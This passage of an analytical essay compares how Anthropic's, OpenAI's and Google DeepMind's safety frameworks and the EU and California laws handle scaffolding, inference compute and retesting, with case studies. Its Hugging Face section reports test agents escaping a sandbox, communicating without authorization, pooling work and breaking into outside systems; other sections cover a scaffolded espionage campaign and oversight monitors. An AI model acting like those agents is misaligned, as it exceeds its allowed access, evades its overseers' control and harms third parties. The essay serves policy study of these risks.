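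Under OpenAI's table of requirements, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, while one that reaches High in self-improvement needs only stronger security. Yet OpenAI would presumably use the self-improving model on its own research, with its best scaffolds and a great deal of inference.

### The revision promised in August 2026

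In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it apparently did not. In early August 2026 it found that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and on 18 August it announced that it would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and still linked to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by early December.

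Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes most of the existing document as dating from 2023. This is fair for the basic design but could mislead readers about the testing rules, which OpenAI rewrote in 2025 with reasoning models and agents in mind.

The announcement had two causes. One was Astra, and the other was an incident during testing in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither was a new scaffold around an old model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

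The incident also exposed a gap in version 2. Its rule on misalignment applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is doubtful whether a test run counts as deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

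OpenAI changed this practice without waiting for a new framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors all other use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

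These rules fit scaffolded models better than anything in version 2, because they depend on whether a model has tools. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, so a search with a hundred attempts gets a hundred times as much monitoring as one attempt. But the minimum level still refers to the model, so a slightly weaker model in an excellent scaffold could be just as dangerous in a test and fall outside the rules.

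In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI said its revised framework would similarly bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Such monitoring limits the damage if OpenAI underestimates a model, but it doesn't determine when to test the model again or how much to spend on the test. A successor framework would still need to specify both.

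### Google DeepMind's shift away from fixed intervals

In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called the tests "early warning evaluations" and wanted a safety buffer below each dangerous level, which it calls a Critical Capability Level.

A sixfold increase in compute was the most that any of the three companies allowed between tests, and a buffer the size of Anthropic's would have left almost no margin. In practice, the three-month interval would usually have triggered a test first, as at Anthropic.

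Google DeepMind dropped both intervals in the second version, in February 2025. It now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It also asked evaluators to give models "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". Like Anthropic and OpenAI, it became more explicit about how to test a model but gave up a fixed number that outsiders could have checked.

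Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adds inference compute to the list. Under it, evaluators should try to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model, given the particular threat. Unlike "best presently-available", this wording looks ahead, and an evaluator could reasonably take it to mean using this year's scaffold and allowing for next year's. But Google DeepMind doesn't define "appropriate" or give a budget.

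The rules on when to test are less suited to scaffolds. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. After each later round of post-training, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It must repeat the full assessment only if it finds that the version is, and that the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks.

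All of this assumes that a gain comes with a new version of the model. The scaffold in the example, published a month after testing, involves no new version or post-training run that would trigger the check. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the warning level if the pace of progress suggests that its buffer is too small, and it also learns from monitoring after release. These provisions would allow it to respond promptly to the scaffold but would not require it to.

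Google DeepMind reports results separately for each major model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), written under version 3.0 of the framework, covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. Version 3.1 combines misalignment with AI research and adds a lower level for models that may be able to notice and evade basic oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, calls this perhaps the most important of the new levels to get right, but says the definition is vague and it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

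### If the scaffold matters more, do the weights matter less?

Google DeepMind has two Critical Capability Levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's similar condition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people, so an expensive, search-heavy scaffold would probably meet it before reaching Google DeepMind's higher level.

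Google DeepMind recommends weaker security for the lower level than for the higher one, partly because of scaffolding. It expects systems of models built into a company's workflows to speed up research much more than any model alone. Stolen weights would then be less useful to a thief, which weakens the case for security measures that would slow innovation.

This has some merit, because a thief who takes the weights does not get Google's internal tools or computing capacity. Ord made a related point about the cost of inference. But rebuilding a scaffold is much easier than training a frontier model. METR's simple scaffolds did about as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents, which suggests that a thief might not lose much. Developers can also train models on the results of search, so an advantage that now comes from the workflow may be in the weights by next year.

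Google DeepMind makes a more convincing argument about testing. For most dangers, outsiders may try much harder to elicit a capability than the company's evaluators do, so the evaluators have to be cautious. AI research is an exception. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder at it than Google does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it surveyed its employees.

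Google DeepMind's rules for internal use depend on the type of risk. For AI research and misalignment, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before "high-risk internal deployments" as well as before release. For weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, it must do so only before external deployment. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders. They may be, but the Hugging Face incident involved no malicious insider. Google DeepMind would have to catch a similar case through its misalignment rules, and the full assessment has a firm deadline only before external release.

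### Revisions with other causes

Many changes to these documents have little to do with scaffolding or inference. OpenAI removed persuasion because it thought the problem had to be addressed across society and through its general usage rules. The framework therefore no longer covers the scaffolded persuasion that Mowshowitz worried about in 2023. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research list, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and outsiders cannot study it fully.

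OpenAI may now also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind likewise considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

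Google DeepMind (2025) listed recommended security levels first among the changes when it announced the second version of its framework. According to the GovAI post, the two main changes in version 3.1 are "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but less than severe, and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced groups. Both could help guard against a model in a better scaffold because they apply some protections earlier, but Google DeepMind did not introduce them for that purpose.

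The changes that respond to reasoning models and agents are mostly in the testing rules: OpenAI's automated evaluations, its inclusion of agents and new features, and both companies' wording on scaffolds, settings and inference compute. The reason the compute intervals disappeared is less clear. Effective compute had become a worse guide to capability, which is a good reason to stop relying on it alone, but not to drop fixed intervals altogether. Google DeepMind also dropped its three-month interval, which did not depend on compute.

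### The frameworks compared

The table compares the first three companies to publish frameworks. None of them specifies a scaffold or an inference budget.

| Developer and version | Instructions on scaffolds and inference | Does a new scaffold trigger a new assessment? | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (2026) | Evaluations required in each Risk Report, but no duty to state the scaffold, attempts or tokens | Not clearly. The next Risk Report, due within three to six months, must cover a model on sale | Yes, for models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research |
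| OpenAI, 2 (2025) | "Best presently-available" scaffolds and the most capable settings | Yes, if OpenAI deploys it as a major agent or feature. No deadline if an outsider builds it | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier, and for any model that reaches Critical |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (2026) | "Appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | No. A materially more capable version of the model does | Yes for AI research and misalignment, if the use is high-risk. Not for misuse |

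OpenAI has the best rule for when to assess scaffolds that it builds itself. For scaffolds that outsiders build, only Anthropic's schedule sets a firm deadline, though the report due then need not include a new test. A developer could combine the two with little extra work by assessing its own new agents before using them and retesting its strongest models on fixed dates with the best public scaffolds.

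The other developers have borrowed from these frameworks and contributed to them. METR's December 2025 list of published policies includes Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of the criteria it uses to decide which capabilities to track, and says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. METR found common elements across the policies, such as capability thresholds, but the table shows that frameworks with these elements can still differ on when to retest.

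METR's list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Moonshot therefore had no listed policy when it decided how to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. With a published framework, outsiders would have known in advance what Moonshot would test for and at what level of capability it would keep the weights private.

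## Do laws based on training compute close the gap?

The EU's rules close much of the gap for the largest models, but California's close little of it. Both laws use training compute to decide which models they apply to. The EU's duties for developers take account of scaffolds and inference compute, and they are stricter than the three company frameworks compared above. California mostly requires large developers to keep promises they wrote themselves. Neither law reliably covers a model that took less compute to train but becomes dangerous through search.

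### Which models the laws apply to

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore about capability. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. Ord points out that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

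California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has no such alternative. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute that customers use to run the finished model. Most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

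### What the EU code requires of a test

Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a code of practice published in July 2025, or in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits every signatory to a safety framework. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories accept that they should consider the software around a model and "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can foresee them.

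Elicitation must be at least state of the art. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and their tests must match its expected use, including scaffolds and tools. If the developer knows of systems that others have built around similar models, such as a rival's much better coding agent, the tests must match those too, unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own model. Evaluators must also have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs.

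The code gives no figure for that compute, although it does specify a budget for thieves. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar description of misusers would have given evaluators a budget to work from. AISI paid about $10 for an average cyber attempt, so €1 million would buy roughly 100,000 attempts.

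Actual tests can be far smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' practices with the code. It records flexible token limits in some cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests. Five attempts would usually miss a capability that appears in only 2 per cent of attempts.

### When the EU code requires a new assessment

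Under the code, a developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", and must repeat whatever parts of the risk assessment no longer hold. The code's examples of what could undermine the case include additional tools, more inference compute, new ways of building the model into systems, and developments that make the earlier tests a poor guide to real use. The scaffold from the earlier example, which an outsider publishes a month after a full round of tests, could qualify under either of the last two.

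The deadline in that case is only "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of the problem. The deadline is much firmer if the developer adds the scaffold to its own product. The code counts a model with different tools as a version of that model, so adding tools can count as a deliberate change. If the change undermines the case for accepting the risk, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

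Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. When they decide whether to accept a risk, they must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements made after the test. This restores a buffer like the one Anthropic dropped in 2024, but with no fixed size. Signatories choose the size themselves and must justify it to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary.

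### California's duty to follow a framework

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds, but the law's list of required contents does not mention elicitation, scaffolds or inference compute. A developer could describe a fairly weak test and still cover everything on the list, although it must also explain how it incorporates industry best practices.

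The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. SB 53 requires a report before the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A scaffold built by an outsider doesn't change anything the developer releases, so it would not trigger a report.

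Another clause excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion would rarely excuse the developer of a model that directs an attack itself. It could matter for a toolkit like Incalmo, in which human experts had already written much of the attack.

SB 53 is stronger on internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A broken promise can therefore violate the law, which makes frameworks more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

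### How OpenAI translates these duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft's policy has the same name) is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. California law obliges OpenAI to follow this document, in which it promises only "state-of-the-art" evaluations, though it keeps the rule that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on capability. The instruction to test with the "best presently-available scaffolds" appears only in the separate Preparedness Framework.

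The table compares the EU code's rules on reassessment with OpenAI's version of them.

| Duty | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of reasons to update a model's report | More post-training, additional tools, more inference compute, new integrations, serious incidents, developments that undermine earlier tests | More post-training, riskier use or integration into OpenAI's systems, serious incidents |
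| Six-monthly update for the most capable models | Not needed if capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged | Not needed if capabilities have not "materially" changed |
| Lighter tests between full assessments | Required at trigger points, which may be based on time, training compute or inference compute | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example after a model update |

In the code, "affordances" include access to tools and computing power. If OpenAI gave an old model more of both, the code's six-monthly exception would no longer apply. OpenAI could still use its own version of the exception if it judged that the model's capabilities were much the same.

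Outsiders have only OpenAI's summary of its framework, and that summary leaves out tools and inference compute, the two examples in the code that apply most directly to a model with fixed weights. These differences do not prove that OpenAI is breaking the code, because the code's lists are only examples and the AI Office is entitled to see the full framework.

### Ord's objection to compute thresholds

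Ord criticizes the first step, in which a law selects models by training compute. His argument depends on whether developers use the extra inference in deployment or in training.

Inference in deployment can take a model past the capability that the threshold was meant to mark, without adding to its training compute. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of the argument, offers a rule of thumb based on the exchange rate discussed earlier:

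effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 27 times more inference to match one at the EU threshold (10²⁵), and about 720 times more to match one at California's (10²⁶). With 10,000 times more, it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷. Gains from inference often stop well before this point, though developers keep finding ways to extend them.

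Inference compute can't easily be added to the threshold, because a compute threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, and the amount of inference depends on how each person uses a model. Ord also considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of extra inference, but this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

Using inference during training creates a different problem. Ord argues that when a developer uses search to produce training data, the compute counts towards the EU threshold. The threshold then works as intended, but the duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the EU market. Until then, a company could greatly improve its best internal model without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore sees value in requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. SB 53's summaries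 of internal risk are a modest step in that direction.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is only a first filter, which picks out a few models for closer study and spares everyone else the expense. Under SB 53, when the state reviews the law's definitions, it should consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether the test is simple and open to outside checks. Training compute does well on all of these criteria, but a capability test does badly on the first because nobody can test a model before it exists.

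Ord accepts much of this. His February 2025 essay said inference scaling was "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but by October he wrote only that it would "complicate" the strategy. The most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, and they also benefit from extra inference. A training-compute threshold that covers them therefore covers the models that can reach the highest capability with search.

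The defense works better for the EU than for California, because a filter is useful only if the closer study that follows is good. The EU code describes that study in some detail, while SB 53 leaves most of it to the developer. The EU can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, though someone has to test the model first to find out what it can do. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left that problem to future legislation.

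There is also pressure to raise the EU threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the code's safety chapter say they wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and warn that the 10²⁵ figure may soon be unsuitable. A higher threshold would keep the group small as training runs grow, but more models that can reach dangerous capabilities with extra inference would fall below it.

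### Proposals to regulate the inference budget

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real example of a model below the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the EU figure, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with that much compute needs only about 4.5 times more inference to perform like one at the threshold.

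Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU code:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model, and support the declaration with signed technical specifications and logs.
- Evaluators would run dangerous-capability tests at several budgets, up to the largest one on offer.
- Developers would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

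The second proposal would add most to the code, which already calls for evaluators to adapt inference compute but does not specify how far. The first would make it possible to check that test. However, a limit per call does not limit the total compute used by a scaffold that makes hundreds of calls, a problem Caparelli Piochi recognizes when discussing agents. A maximum per task would be more informative, though customers could still split up their tasks.

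The poster also acknowledges that the proposals have limits. A developer cannot enforce a budget once a model's weights are open, so it could only disclose one. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can gain the larger model's abilities without extra inference. Records of reasoning are useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer. Better tests also would not help with a model like DeepSeek-R1 unless the law applied to it, which would require the AI Office to designate such models or lower the threshold.

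### What the Commission can now enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In principle, its evaluators could rerun a company's tests with a better scaffold or a larger budget. A public body can afford the compute for a set of cyber tests like AISI's, but skilled staff may be harder to find. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

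The first dispute is over whether the Act covers tests inside companies. In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

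*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes two relevant exemptions in the Act. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. This exemption is arguably narrow, and it would be hard to apply to a model that a company intends to sell. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Companies have a better argument under Article 2(8), because it describes tests of an unreleased model almost exactly.

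The Commission may disagree. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, but on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The answer may depend on what else a company was doing with the model. A general-purpose model comes under the Act once a company puts a system built on it into service, even if only its own staff use that system. The Act could therefore cover a model used in an internal research agent but not the same model in a test environment. If Article 2(8) exempts such tests, the code's rules on elicitation would have no legal force when evaluators give a model its strongest scaffolds and remove its safeguards.

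## What happened when capability reached the thresholds?

In two of the main cases since 2025, a threshold written in advance shaped the developer's response. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted its Astra model. In the other main cases, developers responded to an attack, an accident or their own expectations. Scaffolding and heavy inference contributed to two real incidents, and the warning did not come from a capability test in either case.

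| Case | What raised the capability | What revealed it | What decided the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | A new model | An assessment that could not rule out the threshold | A written rule, applied early |
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Outsiders' scaffold around a released model | Investigation of misuse | Action against misuse, with no threshold involved |
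| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | A new research model, very long reasoning, and agents that pooled their work | Security teams at both companies | Emergency measures |
| Astra and the training pause, August 2026 | A new model | Internal tests and expert judgment | A written threshold, on top of a slowdown already under way |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Nothing yet, since the model did not exist | The expectations of the company's leaders | Judgment outside the rules |

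### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it was concerned that the model might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but the policy then in force put the burden of proof on the company. *Activating ASL-3 protections* nevertheless calls the decision proactive and says the policy allowed Anthropic to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed, which does not fully fit with that burden of proof. Doubt was a sufficient reason to act in either case, but the rule required the decision if Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, whereas the decision was a precaution if Anthropic made it before finishing the assessment.

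The written standard also specified what Anthropic had to build. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it started preparing them for later models. The safeguards included classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which helps because the files are so large that stealing them would take a lot of time or bandwidth.

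*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a discussion of whether Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment. One commenter could not see a clear difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and wondered whether calling the step "precautionary and provisional" meant that Anthropic had technically kept its original promise. The worry is reasonable, because a company can use a provisional label to adopt safeguards while leaving open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests cleared the model.

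The new safeguards on use were also narrow. They covered help with weapons of these four kinds and left hacking to Anthropic's other measures.

### The espionage campaign

Six months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group built its own scaffold around Claude Code, which is itself a scaffold. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers automated 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work and targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) describes an AI agent at the core of the operation, with little human involvement.

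The attackers did this without new weights. Mowshowitz warned in 2023 that outsiders would find uses for a model that its developer's evaluators had missed, and here a well-resourced group worked hard to find them.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures how much of the labor Claude did, not how much more the group achieved with Claude than it could have without it. A state-backed group could presumably have done much of the same work by hand, more slowly and with more people. The figure also doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The campaign is good evidence that outsiders can build a dangerous scaffold around a commercial model, but weak evidence that Anthropic's tests had underestimated Claude.

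*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the campaign's discovery to Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse rather than evaluating model capabilities. No capability threshold applied, because the policy then in force listed cyber attacks only as something to keep assessing. Anthropic disrupted the campaign as it would any other serious abuse of its service.

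This supports Davidson and colleagues' argument that a developer can partly make up for a thin safety margin by watching how customers use its model. But by the time the team investigated, the operation had already chosen its targets. If the group behind it had used an open-weight model, that model's developer would have had nothing to investigate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several models escaped an isolated test environment while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

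The capability came from several sources. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI considered it more capable, so a rule based on size would hardly have distinguished them. The agents mainly responsible for the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning. Agents that were supposed to work alone also found unauthorized ways to communicate, shared their discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI concluded that the agents probably achieved far more by pooling their work and computing power than any one of them could have alone.

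That undermines an assumption behind most budgeted tests, which is that a hundred attempts, each with its own token limit, will produce a hundred independent results. In this incident, separate attempts merged into something closer to one large multi-agent system, with a combined budget that nobody at OpenAI had chosen. The formula for repeated sampling does not apply to such a group, and the limit on each attempt no longer describes the resources used to produce a result.

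The test also encouraged risky behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, and as they used more reasoning, some tried riskier things. Besides raising scores, extra inference may therefore give an agent that cannot solve a task more time to try something the evaluators never intended.

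The frameworks had hardly considered that a scaffold could also make a model less dangerous. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure when given the same kind of task. Running the model with ChatGPT's production scaffold and standing instructions could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. The July tests had used neither, and OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The frameworks tell evaluators to do this because it makes the results more informative, but in July it also made the test more dangerous.

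Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. One OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage at the start of July were unaware of their significance. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

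OpenAI's first response was an emergency halt to research runs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let the runs resume case by case. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model. In its first statement on the incident, later updated, OpenAI (2026) said it would take the findings to its safety committees under the Preparedness Framework when the investigation was over. OpenAI thus stopped the work without waiting for a capability rating, and the framework's role was to guide the review afterwards.

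Most cyber tests used simulated networks without defenders, so it was uncertain how far their results would carry over to real systems. The incident is better evidence on this point than any benchmark. OpenAI now accepts that the results carry over at least in part, although human defenders at Hugging Face and their own AI agents contained the attack.

### Astra and the two-week pause

OpenAI was slowing down before it reached any conclusion about Astra. At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The following week, members of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing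 cyber capabilities* (2026).

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, which had taken no part in the July incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence was expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. A model can reach Critical by attacking unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. It described the change as a significant advance in coding and cybersecurity, but did not say how much came from training and how much from inference.

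Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's framework as requiring a pause in development once a model reaches Critical, to give the company time to work out safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and said that further development would continue safely under the tighter controls.

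OpenAI has two defenses. It had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and the new controls could count as the safeguards the framework called for. Both are plausible, but the second depends on whether the controls were good enough, and OpenAI was writing that standard in the same weeks it was judging its own work against it.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, and many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The pause went further than the framework by covering models other than the one that might be Critical, but it fell short of the framework by allowing training and testing of Astra to continue wherever they met the new requirements.

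Fortune reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That claim is hard to reconcile with what Altman said in July and with the statement of 18 August, which gives both the incident and Astra as reasons. Most likely, the incident started the slowdown and the Astra finding made it stricter.

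OpenAI also acknowledged in the statement that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. OpenAI learned from the threshold that it had a problem, but it had to design the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had one.

Anthropic did not follow at first. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might make such a pause necessary. However, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a 10 August article on US Representative Lieu's website, had already named Anthropic among the companies with recent security incidents.

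### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than were in place at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage in full. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

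No test could have prompted it either, because there was no model to test. Amodei was acting on a forecast. In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to catch up.

Since 8 July, Anthropic had been working under version 3.4 of its policy, in which it promises to delay only models past the automated-research threshold. Amodei presented the company's new measures as voluntary, unilateral steps that it hoped to formalize over time. Starting again also depends on Anthropic's own judgment. It may wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", and outsiders have no published measure for checking that progress.

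Some coverage conflated several decisions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release and to its use by employees, but the passages it quotes from Amodei concern other steps. Anthropic had paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The limit on internal use is the most relevant to scaffolding because it restricts what staff can do with existing weights.

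A delay in pretraining does much less to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones them by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure is a little too low. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. There is no evidence for this, but the weakness it points to is real, since Anthropic can spend the six weeks on scaffolds, search and reinforcement learning for the models it already has.

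Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may matter that much to Anthropic's position in the race even if Lifland is right about the technology. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the teams that build Anthropic's models are also losing more than 100 employees, on top of dozens of technical staff the company had already moved to safety and security work.

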